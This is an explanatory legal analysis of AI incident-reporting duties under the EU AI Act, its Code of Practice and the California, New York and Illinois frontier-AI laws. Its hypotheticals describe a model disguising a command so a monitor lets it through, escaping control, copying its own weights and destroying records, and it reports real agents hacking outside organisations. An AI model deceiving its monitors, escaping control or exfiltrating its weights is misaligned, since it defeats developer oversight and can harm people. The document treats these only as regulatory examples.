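Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers a route that doesn't depend on any planned release:

1. A model with the tools and permissions to act is part of an AI system. Article 3(1) defines such systems without requiring outside users.
2. Under Article 3(11), a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.
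3. Recital 97 provides that when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
4. The duties on general-purpose models then apply, even though no customer has seen the model.

Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose. If the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it would regulate a company's weaker internal tools and leave out its most capable ones. Andrš (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

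The second step requires use in the EU, but most of the leading developers do much of their work in the United States. Pistillo suggests that access for staff in a European office might be enough, but admits that nobody yet knows how the courts will read "in the Union". The third step depends on a recital, which can help interpret an article but can't override one. Pistillo gives little weight to the same recital's sentence about purely internal processes.

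Pistillo also accepts two exceptions. One is Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act any testing done before a model is deployed. Pistillo counts internal deployment as well as public release, so a model that escapes during its first tests, before the company deploys it internally, may fall outside the Act even on this reading.

Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which separates small-scale, controlled experiments from research that improves a product. On this reading, a small model built to study how neural networks work would be exempt, but one that helps train the company's next product would not. Pistillo concedes, however, that science can also be done at very large scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider.

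The table compares these readings for a model above both the American and the EU thresholds.

| Situation | California | EU: duties start at market placement | EU: duties run across the lifecycle | EU: internal use counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training for release in the EU | Probably covered | Not covered | Covered | Not yet covered |
| In its first tests, with no release planned | Covered | Not covered | Only if it shares a pre-training run with a released model | Probably not covered |
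| Working as an agent for staff in the EU, with no release planned | Covered | Covered only if essential to a product or if it affects people's rights | Only if it shares a pre-training run with a released model | Covered |
| Released in the EU | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

### What the Commission has said

The Commission favours the lifecycle reading. It told Tech Policy Press that the duties on an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Soares also reported that Brussels had acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident during testing in May 2026, which suggests the Commission doesn't regard testing as exempt in itself.

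Neither statement settles the matter for a model that a developer never intends to release. The European Commission will enforce the Act according to its guidelines, but these don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. A dispute over those investigations could give the Court its first chance to rule.

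Opinion outside the Commission is divided. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing and resources. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, saw no clear consensus on how those powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation centred on placing products on the market.

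Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled, but these powers do little about a model that was never available. Requests for information are more useful for such models. According to Huxiu, the Office sent its first requests to more than 30 providers in August, and a provider that gives a false or incomplete answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

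## What must be reported under the American state laws?

In California, New York and Illinois, a frontier developer must report every "critical safety incident". AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds, which New York and Illinois adopted word for word.

| Kind of event | Does it require death or injury? | Does property damage alone count? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, change to or theft of model weights | Yes | No |
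| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No | Yes, above $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model | Yes | No |
| Deception of the developer | No, but it must show increased catastrophic risk | Not needed |

### Access to model weights

The first category covers only unauthorised acts that result in death or bodily injury, namely accessing a model's weights (its parameters), changing them or copying them out of the developer's systems. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

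Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of Alder's model in March. Nobody gets hurt, so Alder doesn't have to report the theft. In September, someone uses the stolen copy to plan a poisoning, and ten people fall ill. The theft has now arguably resulted in bodily injury, so Alder would have to report it once it discovers the connection. But Alder can't monitor a copy that runs on someone else's computers, so it may never discover the connection. The category therefore provides poor early warning, because a report would be most useful to the authorities in March.

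A minor injury is enough, because the category refers to "bodily injury", whereas the definition of catastrophic risk refers to "serious injury". The laws also don't specify who must gain access, so an employee acting without permission would count, and a model that copied its own weights probably would too.

### Harm from a catastrophic risk

The second category covers disasters on the scale that the laws call catastrophic, and property damage alone can reach that scale. The model must have contributed materially to the harm by doing one of three things:

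- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight excludes some very large disasters. If a criminal gang directed a model through each stage of a cyberattack that cost power companies $2 billion, the second item wouldn't cover it, because humans supervised the attack. The third probably wouldn't either, because the model did what its users wanted.

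The laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

### Loss of control

The third category needs only one injury, but the injury must come from a "loss of control", which none of the three laws defines.

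Loss of control can be read narrowly, to cover only cases where the model evades control, or more widely, to cover any case where nobody can stop or correct the model. Suppose one of Alder's agents runs the forklifts in a warehouse. A network fault blocks the stop command, and a forklift crushes a worker's foot. The agent didn't evade control, so Alder would have to report the accident only under the wider reading. The text gives that reading some support, because the definition of catastrophic risk uses the word "evading" and the loss-of-control category doesn't.

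Property damage doesn't count in this category, however large. If an agent escapes Alder's control and destroys $400 million worth of a bank's records without injuring anyone, the event doesn't qualify, and the damage is too small for the second category.

### Deception of the developer

The fourth category has the most conditions. Suppose Alder uses its model to write code on its own systems, where a monitoring program checks every command. The model disguises a command so that the monitor lets it through, and gains access to a server that Alder had closed to it. Alder has to report this only if all six of the following are true:

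1. **The model is a frontier model.**
2. **It used deceptive techniques.** The laws don't define these. Disguising a command would count, but openly ignoring an instruction would not.
3. **It used them against the frontier developer.** Deceiving a customer, or a customer's own monitoring software, doesn't count.
4. **It used them to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.** A false statement that a task is finished would usually fail this condition. An unsuccessful attempt probably passes, since the wording doesn't require the controls to fail.
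5. **It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.** If Alder had set up the server as bait to test for deception, it would owe no report. If Alder was testing the model's programming skill and the deception came as a surprise, this exception wouldn't apply.
6. **The manner of the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".**

The sixth condition probably excludes the most events and is the hardest to apply. It would be hard to argue that the risk of a catastrophe had increased if the closed server held the staff canteen's menus, but much easier if it held the software that keeps the model from reaching the internet. The laws set no baseline for measuring the increase. Alder could compare the risk with its estimate before the event, with an earlier model or with the level that its own framework accepts, and get different answers. The developer makes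 this judgement first, and if it decides that the risk hasn't increased, the authorities may never learn that there was a judgement to make.

### How the definitions narrowed

The same four categories covered much more in July 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, records the wording at that time:

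- Any unauthorised access to the weights counted, even if nobody got hurt.
- Loss of control counted if it caused death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property".
- Deception of the developer counted without any evidence of increased catastrophic risk.
- The definition of catastrophic risk included models that only assisted in a cyberattack, and harm could add up over a whole "scheme, or course of conduct". The final law requires a single incident.

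The same committee's September 2025 analysis described a narrower bill, which legislators had amended to address opponents' concerns. The analysis said that certain categories now required actual harm, which describes the change to the weights category well but not the changes to the other two. Loss of control already required harm, and the amendment removed property damage from the kinds of harm that count. Deception still doesn't have to cause harm to be reportable, but it must now show increased risk.

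New York's definition changed more. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, which required reports of a "safety incident". This meant either a known case of critical harm, the bill's term for a disaster, or one of four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request
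- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of the weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of the model.

This definition covered near misses. The final text, which the governor signed in March 2026, replaced it with California's four categories. Some secondary sources still mix the versions. Gluck's comparison attributes the "demonstrable evidence" test to the New York act and adds loss of property to California's loss-of-control category, but neither is in the enacted laws.

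The table applies the drafts and the final laws to four invented events. In each, the model is above the compute threshold and nobody gets hurt.

| Event | SB 53, July 2025 | New York bill, June 2025 | Final laws in all three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights | Report | Report if it shows increased risk | No report |
| An agent escapes control and destroys $10 million of data | Report | Report if it shows increased risk | No report |
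| A model deceives its developer's monitor, with no sign of increased catastrophic risk | Report | No report | No report |
| A developer's safety controls fail critically, with clear evidence of increased risk but no deception | No report | Report | No report |

There is a reasonable case for narrowing the drafts. The July version of SB 53 would have required a report each time a model hid a trivial shortcut from its developer's monitoring, and New York's bill let developers decide how much evidence of increased risk was enough. But the final laws still let developers decide this in the deception category. Removing the theft of a frontier model's weights from the list also seems to reduce early warning without making the law much clearer, since such a theft is neither trivial nor hard to define.

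New York's legislators kept their 72-hour reporting deadline and a duty to report that starts when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. According to City & State New York (2025), the governor had proposed giving developers 15 days, as California does, and requiring reports only of incidents that had definitely taken place.

### What still differs among the states

| | California | New York | Illinois |
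|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief | Learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
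| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start of the reporting duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 Alder's engineers find strong evidence that a model escaped their control and injured someone, and confirm it on 10 March. Alder must report by 4 March in New York and Illinois. In California the deadline is 16 March if the first evidence counts as discovery, and 25 March if only the confirmation does.

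New York's law gives two starting points for the reporting period, joined by "or", so a developer might argue that it can wait for a formal determination. But that reading would make the reasonable-belief test redundant. Illinois avoids the problem by using only the reasonable-belief test.

The 24-hour rule applies only when a developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk, so the event must already qualify as a critical safety incident. A model that is out of control in a hospital's network but has not yet hurt anyone doesn't meet the loss-of-control definition, so the 24-hour duty probably doesn't apply unless the event also qualifies as deception. The rule mainly helps when an incident has injured one person and threatens others.

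In New York, a developer that gives this urgent warning to the police or another safety authority must still report to the state office within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

#### Contents and confidentiality

The reports can be very short. Each state's reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use was involved. The laws don't expressly require the developer to name the model, explain the cause or describe what it has done to prevent a repeat. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. New York's office could fill some of these gaps, because the New York State Senate's text lets it consider requiring further information after an incident.

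In all three states, members of the public can also report incidents. The authorities must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests, but officials can share them with other parts of government. California and Illinois require officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety before sharing reports, while New York makes this optional. New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, who enforces the act. In Illinois, the attorney general receives every report directly.

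#### Penalties

Both California and New York cut their maximum penalties while revising their bills. The September committee analysis shows that California's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York's maximum for a first violation fell by the same amount, and its maximum for repeat violations fell from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Since only companies that pass the $500 million revenue test face these fines, a first fine is at most 0.2% of a company's revenue. The publicity from a lawsuit may well deter these companies more than the fine.

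### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's act passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Incident reporting starts when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, because the act sets no separate date for it. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many other substantive obligations begin in 2028.

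The audits may be a limited check on incident reporting. The Illinois General Assembly applied them only to the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and put incident reporting in a different section. An auditor would check whether a company follows its own procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, but need not check whether it reported every incident to the state.

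Illinois, like California, protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities that their employer has broken the act, including by failing to report. New York's act has no such protection, so employees there may be less likely to reveal a missing report. Illinois and New York both require large developers to file an ownership disclosure, which they must renew every year in Illinois and every two years in New York.

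### Summaries of internal-use risk assessments

California also requires large frontier developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, even if no incident has occurred. Such an assessment might estimate how likely a coding agent is to get around the company's oversight.

These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. California doesn't require the office to approve that schedule, but the New York and Illinois laws provide for the authority to agree to it.

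This duty partly makes up for the narrow list of incidents, because an assessment can cover events that haven't hurt anyone. If Alder were a large developer and its agent had disguised a command without increasing catastrophic risk, the next summary might include the episode. But the act doesn't require summaries to list such events, and a summary can leave out a great deal. The duty also covers only assessments that the developer has carried out. Its framework must describe how it assesses risk from internal use, so it can't avoid assessments altogether, but it has much freedom over how often and how thoroughly it does them.

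The public will see little of developers' internal-use assessments. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish them on their websites, but the final law keeps even the summaries confidential. The yearly report that California's office must produce covers only critical safety incidents.

### Reports received so far

The California Office of Emergency Services' web page on SB 53, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers and the public can submit incident reports. Developers can also use it to submit internal-use summaries. The page does not give the number of reports or summaries submitted.

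The office's anonymised yearly reports start in 2027. There are so few frontier developers that even a brief description of an incident could identify the company. The first report may therefore contain little more than the number of incidents.

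## What is a serious incident under the EU AI Act?

The American state laws list particular kinds of event, such as losing control of a model. The EU AI Act lists harmful outcomes instead. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to at least one of these:

- (a) a person dies or suffers serious harm to their health
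- (b) critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible
- (c) someone breaches duties under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- (d) property or the environment suffers serious harm.

The Act does not define "incident" or explain how much harm is serious. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) offers answers to both. It counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour as incidents or malfunctions. The fault can therefore be quite ordinary, and whether it counts as a serious incident depends almost entirely on the harm that follows.

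Near misses don't count as serious incidents, because the fault must lead to harm. The EU's network security directive, NIS2, does cover incidents that could cause severe disruption but haven't.

### How serious the harm must be

The Commission drew on its guidance on medical devices to define serious harm to health. Harm is serious if it threatens someone's life, puts them in hospital, keeps them there longer or impairs a body function, even temporarily. A psychological illness counts if it impairs day-to-day functioning.

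Disruption of infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible, and the second condition excludes far more events. Under the draft, a disruption is serious if, for example, it threatens lives or disrupts social and economic activity. It is irreversible if, for example, it destroys specialised equipment that is hard to replace, contaminates soil or water, or corrupts essential records beyond recovery. If an AI system blacks out a city for two days before power returns, the disruption is serious but reversible, so the blackout would be a serious incident only if it harmed people or property. If the system wipes a hospital's patient records and there is no backup, the disruption is probably both serious and irreversible.

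The wording on fundamental rights does not include "serious", so read literally it would cover the unlawful rejection of a single job applicant. The draft limits reports to infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. The Commission's argument that Article 73 covers only serious incidents is circular, because Article 3(49) defines serious incidents and includes these infringements without any test of scale. The Commission argues more convincingly that, without a filter, authorities would receive many reports that need no action. A court could still prefer the literal reading.

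The draft's main economic test for property is whether the damage leaves the item unfit for its intended purpose. The damage should also exceed 5% of the purchase price, which is €10,000 for a €200,000 lorry. Other factors include cultural value and the effect on people's livelihoods. The test for environmental harm is based partly on EU environmental law and covers how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible.

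### What "directly or indirectly" covers

Under the European Commission's draft guidance, an AI system causes harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred in that form without the system's fault. The system can cause harm indirectly, through a human decision. In one of the draft's examples, a system analyses a medical image wrongly, and a doctor who relies on the analysis chooses the wrong treatment, which harms the patient. The system's error did not cause the harm if the doctor would have chosen the same treatment anyway.

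In another example, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a lender refuses them a loan. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) treats such a refusal as reportable. The example does show that a lender's decision doesn't break the causal link, but a single refusal would probably not meet the draft's requirement of large-scale interference with rights. A system that marked down everyone from certain neighbourhoods would meet it.

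The draft excludes harm from users' own unexpected errors and covers only the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The EU definition is still broader than the American ones in an important way, because it doesn't require a loss of control. If an AI system sets a fatal drug dose at a hospital technician's request, the death can be a serious incident in the EU, though not a reportable one in California.

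### Article 73 and Article 55

The provider of a high-risk system reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires the report immediately after the provider has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one. It also sets outer limits, which run from when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident:

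- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which harms the shared interests of people in several member states
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for anything else.

A provider that doesn't yet know enough can file an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, such as by overwriting log files. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which according to Latham & Watkins can include a recall.

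The company that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has a separate duty to inform the provider and the authorities of a serious incident. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the draft guidance gives the deployer 24 hours to do so. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

Some reports on high-risk systems go to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, applies this to systems whose maker also built the underlying model and to systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Office must promptly pass the information to the authority in the provider's home country. The reporting deadlines stay the same.

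Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report it to the AI Office "without undue delay", but to national authorities only "as appropriate".

Article 55 sets no deadline in days, so Schwab and colleagues conclude that the duty lacks an element it needs to be enforceable in practice. That may be too strong, since a court could surely find a six-month delay undue. But a provider can't tell from the Act whether ten days is too slow.

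### Did the Digital Omnibus postpone Article 73?

The Digital Omnibus left the start date of Article 73 at 2 August 2026. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, gives the same date. But the article probably won't apply to any AI systems until the postponed high-risk rules start, in December 2027 or, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, in August 2028. The deployer's duty to inform others is in the postponed part of the Act, so it also starts later.

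Even then, many systems will remain exempt. If a high-risk system was on the market before these dates, Article 111(2) applies the Act to it only if its design later changes significantly. For example, a company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 would not have to report serious incidents involving that tool in 2029 if the design were still the same. A recital extends the exemption to copies that the company sells after the rules start. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

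The guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission didn't publish a draft until 26 September, and it took comments until 7 November. The final version had not appeared by summer 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The guidance is less urgent now that the high-risk rules have been postponed.

The draft is also out of date on machinery. It treats AI systems in machinery as covered by Article 73, but the Omnibus has since moved machinery to a list of products that the article doesn't cover. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028.

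### A definition written for systems, applied to models

Article 55 requires model providers to report "serious incidents", but the only definition of that term, in Article 3(49), refers to an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system. An AI system is a working product, such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool, and a model is the component that generates its outputs. The European Commission acknowledges this mismatch in the draft guidance, but refers model providers elsewhere.

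One solution is to read "AI system" in the definition as "model". Suppose another company builds a customer-service agent on Alder's model, and the agent destroys a client's accounts because that company wrote the agent's instructions badly. On this reading, Alder might not have to report the incident, because the system malfunctioned but the model arguably followed its instructions.

Another solution is to keep the definition and have model providers report incidents with any system that contains their model. Alder would then have to report the lost accounts, although it doesn't control the agent and may not hear about the loss. This reading fits the text better, since a model can hardly hurt anyone except as part of a system. It also gives a much larger duty to a provider whose model runs inside thousands of other companies' products.

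Neither reading covers a theft of Alder's weights that hasn't yet hurt anyone, because no system has malfunctioned and none of the four outcomes has occurred.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the duty

The Code of Practice addresses these problems in its ninth commitment, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes as the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out what the signatory must report:

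1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. which model was involved
5. the evidence of the model's involvement
6. what the provider has done or intends to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. the root cause, including the relevant inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed
9. connected patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

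The reports focus on the model's involvement, so the provider doesn't have to decide whether a fault was in the model or in the system around it. The provider has to supply each item only to the best of its knowledge, and submitting a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

The provider submits the first seven items in an initial report, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm. It then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Suppose Alder has signed the Code and discovers on 1 March that someone has stolen its weights. Its initial report is due on 6 March. If it files that day, its first update is due on 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. act legal points out that the Commission's template for these reports has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate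 or final.

The Code also requires signatories to keep their records for at least five years. Much of the relevant information may come from other companies. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) states that downstream companies and users must report serious incidents to the signatory or the AI Office, but a voluntary code can't bind anyone who hasn't signed it.

#### Cybersecurity breaches

Alder's initial report is due within five days because the Code has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights out of the developer's systems. Article 3(49) has no such category. The Code is also broader than the three state laws, which cover stolen weights only once someone has died or been injured.

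The Code already sets a deadline for each of the four outcomes in the Act, so the five-day limit for breaches would be largely redundant if it covered only breaches that also lead to one of those outcomes. A developer might still argue for that reading. A company that hasn't signed the Code has a stronger objection. It could argue that the Code can't add a fifth outcome to the Act, so a theft of weights is not a serious incident until it causes harm.

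Under the Code, a signatory reports data on other near misses only when it can reasonably assume a connection with a serious incident, so the AI Office learns of them alongside a harm or a breach rather than beforehand. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies the same gap, noting that no deadline obviously applies when a model behaves in unintended ways without any concrete consequence.

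The Commission can partly close this gap by asking companies for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, although this is not itself an incident.

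### One event under several laws

Other EU laws have their own incident duties, and one event can fall under several of them. Suppose that in September 2028 a French hospital group starts using a newly launched AI tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The tool is a medical device and runs on Alder's model, which is in the EU's systemic-risk category. After Alder releases a faulty update, the tool rates patients with foreign-sounding names as less urgent in all 40 of the group's hospitals. It also exposes patient records, freezes the admissions system and brings down an insurer's claims service. One patient dies while waiting.

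| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection (GDPR) | Hospital group | Exposed records | Data protection authority | 72 hours, where feasible |
| Network security (NIS2) | Hospital group | Frozen admissions system | National cybersecurity team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| Financial resilience (DORA) | Insurer | Failed claims service, if it counts as a major incident | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it |
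| Medical devices (MDR) | Maker of the tool | Death | Medical device authority | 10 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Maker of the tool | Unequal treatment | Authority that France chooses for this purpose | 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 55 and the Code | Alder | Death and the model's part in it | AI Office | 10 days |

Article 73 does not require a report of a death linked to an AI medical device. For medical devices, the article limits reports to infringements of fundamental rights, because device law already covers physical harm. Software that analyses scans for diagnosis is normally a medical device, so the Commission's example of a wrong medical analysis would usually not need an Article 73 report either.

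A similar limit applies to providers of other high-risk systems if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on them. In its draft guidance, the European Commission reads this limit broadly and treats every high-risk system that helps run critical infrastructure as covered by NIS2 and a related directive on critical entities. Providers of those systems would therefore report only violations of rights. One of the Commission's examples of such a violation is a system that rations electricity by a proxy for household income and systematically cuts off poorer areas.

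That reading would make the Act's infrastructure category almost irrelevant to the systems most likely to disrupt infrastructure. It also seems hard to reconcile with the article, which exempts providers that are subject to equivalent duties. NIS2 covers the electricity company but not necessarily the software company that sold it the system. Elsewhere, the same draft states that if a provider learns that its system caused an irreversible disruption, and that the electricity company has reported the disruption under NIS2, the provider should treat it as a serious incident under the AI Act. The final guidance will have to adopt one of these positions.

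These limits spare companies some duplicate reports, but they mean a count of Article 73 reports would miss many of the deaths and outages that AI systems cause. Freshfields notes that the draft template for high-risk systems has a field for other incident-reporting duties, which would help authorities link reports about the same event. The Commission has also proposed a single EU entry point for several kinds of incident report.

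National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident reported to them under Article 73. Both kinds of AI Act reports therefore reach the Commission in some form, which partly answers Mengesha and colleagues' concern that the reports end up in different places.

### EU and state deadlines compared

The EU deadlines depend on the kind of harm, while each American state has an ordinary deadline and a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. For the states, the table gives the ordinary deadline. It assumes that each event meets the relevant law's other conditions, and it ignores the limits on Article 73 for systems that other EU laws cover.

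| Event | Article 73: high-risk systems | Code: models with systemic risk | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of control kills someone | 10 days | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| A loss of control seriously injures someone | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of infrastructure, with nobody hurt | 2 days | 2 days | 15 days, if damage exceeds $1 billion | 72 hours, if damage exceeds $1 billion |
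| Theft of model weights, with nobody hurt | No report | 5 days | No report | No report |
| Large-scale discrimination | 15 days, or 2 if a widespread infringement | 15 days | No report | No report |
| A model deceives its developer and increases catastrophic risk, with nobody hurt | No report | No report | 15 days | 72 hours |

The Code's reporting periods start when a signatory learns that its model was involved. Suppose Alder learns on 1 March 2027 that its model has escaped and killed someone, and that the danger has passed. It must report to New York and Illinois by 4 March, to the AI Office by 11 March and to California by 16 March. If the model had instead copied its weights to an outside server without deceiving Alder or hurting anyone, Alder would have to report only to the AI Office, by 6 March.

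## How much harm does each rule require?

In the European Union, one death can be enough to require a report. In California, New York and Illinois, the main numerical threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, addresses harm to thousands of people.

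Much of this gap exists because the figures have different purposes. The EU figure describes harm that a company must report after it happens, while OpenAI's describes a risk that the company plans for in advance. The state laws use one figure for both purposes.

### How the state threshold works

SB 53 (AGORA's copy) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold. The harm must also come from a kind of conduct the law lists, such as expert-level help with a chemical weapon. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same threshold figures, as does legislation from the Illinois General Assembly.

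Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so an event that kills 30 people and seriously injures 25 meets the casualty threshold. Casualties and financial damage do not count together, so an event with 40 serious injuries and $900 million in damage falls below both thresholds. Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data counts. None of the three laws defines "serious injury", but the European Commission's draft guidance explains in some detail what counts as serious harm to health.

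The single-incident condition may exclude more harm than the numerical thresholds do. A chatbot whose wrong medical advice killed one person a week would kill about 520 people in ten years, without any single incident coming near the threshold. If a model evaded control at a chemical plant and caused an explosion that killed 51 people, that single incident would meet the threshold.

It is also unclear how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has "materialised", which is one of the ways an event becomes reportable. Suppose a model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds, and the attack kills three. The better reading is probably that the risk did not materialise, because the laws define it as a risk of more than 50 casualties, though one could argue that it materialised on a smaller scale than feared.

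The word "foreseeable" raises a similar problem. On a strict reading, a disaster that nobody could have foreseen was never a catastrophic risk, so a developer wouldn't have to report it on this ground. A court would probably ask what a reasonable developer could have foreseen. Under that test, a company at least couldn't avoid reporting a disaster just because it had failed to foresee it.

SB 53 uses wider definitions in its whistleblower protections. Under these definitions, a catastrophic risk can come from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident even if it damages only property. An Alder employee who works on these risks could therefore be legally protected for warning the attorney general about a smaller model, even though Alder would not have to report that model's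 incidents.

### New York's earlier threshold

Before it was amended, New York's act set a higher casualty threshold. It covered "critical harms", which Davis Wright Tremaine described in December 2025 as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Under California's SB 53, 51 casualties are enough. Gluck compares SB 53 with that version of New York's act and mistakenly calls California's threshold the higher one.

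The earlier New York definition was broader in another respect, because it had no single-incident condition. It was narrower when another person inflicted the harm. In that case, all of the following had to be true:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
- The person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities.
- Someone could reasonably have prevented or mitigated that conduct.

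If a criminal had used Alder's model to poison 200 people in a way that nobody could reasonably have prevented, the law would not have attributed the harm to Alder. According to Gluck's comparison of the final texts, New York dropped these limits. A large developer there can still argue that someone or something else was responsible for the harm.

### What the state laws exclude

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California, New York and Illinois all have exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and harm to which the model didn't materially contribute. California and New York also don't count any loss in the value of equity. California legislators added the exclusions for public information, federal activity and equity to address opposition to the state's bill, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection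 for a hearing on 11 September.

The exclusion for public information covers only what people can get from sources other than foundation models. If a model repeats a page of a chemistry textbook, the risk from that page doesn't count, but if it spends a week diagnosing a novice's failed experiments, the risk probably does, because no textbook offers anything similar. A developer also can't rely on the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, since that chatbot runs on a foundation model too.

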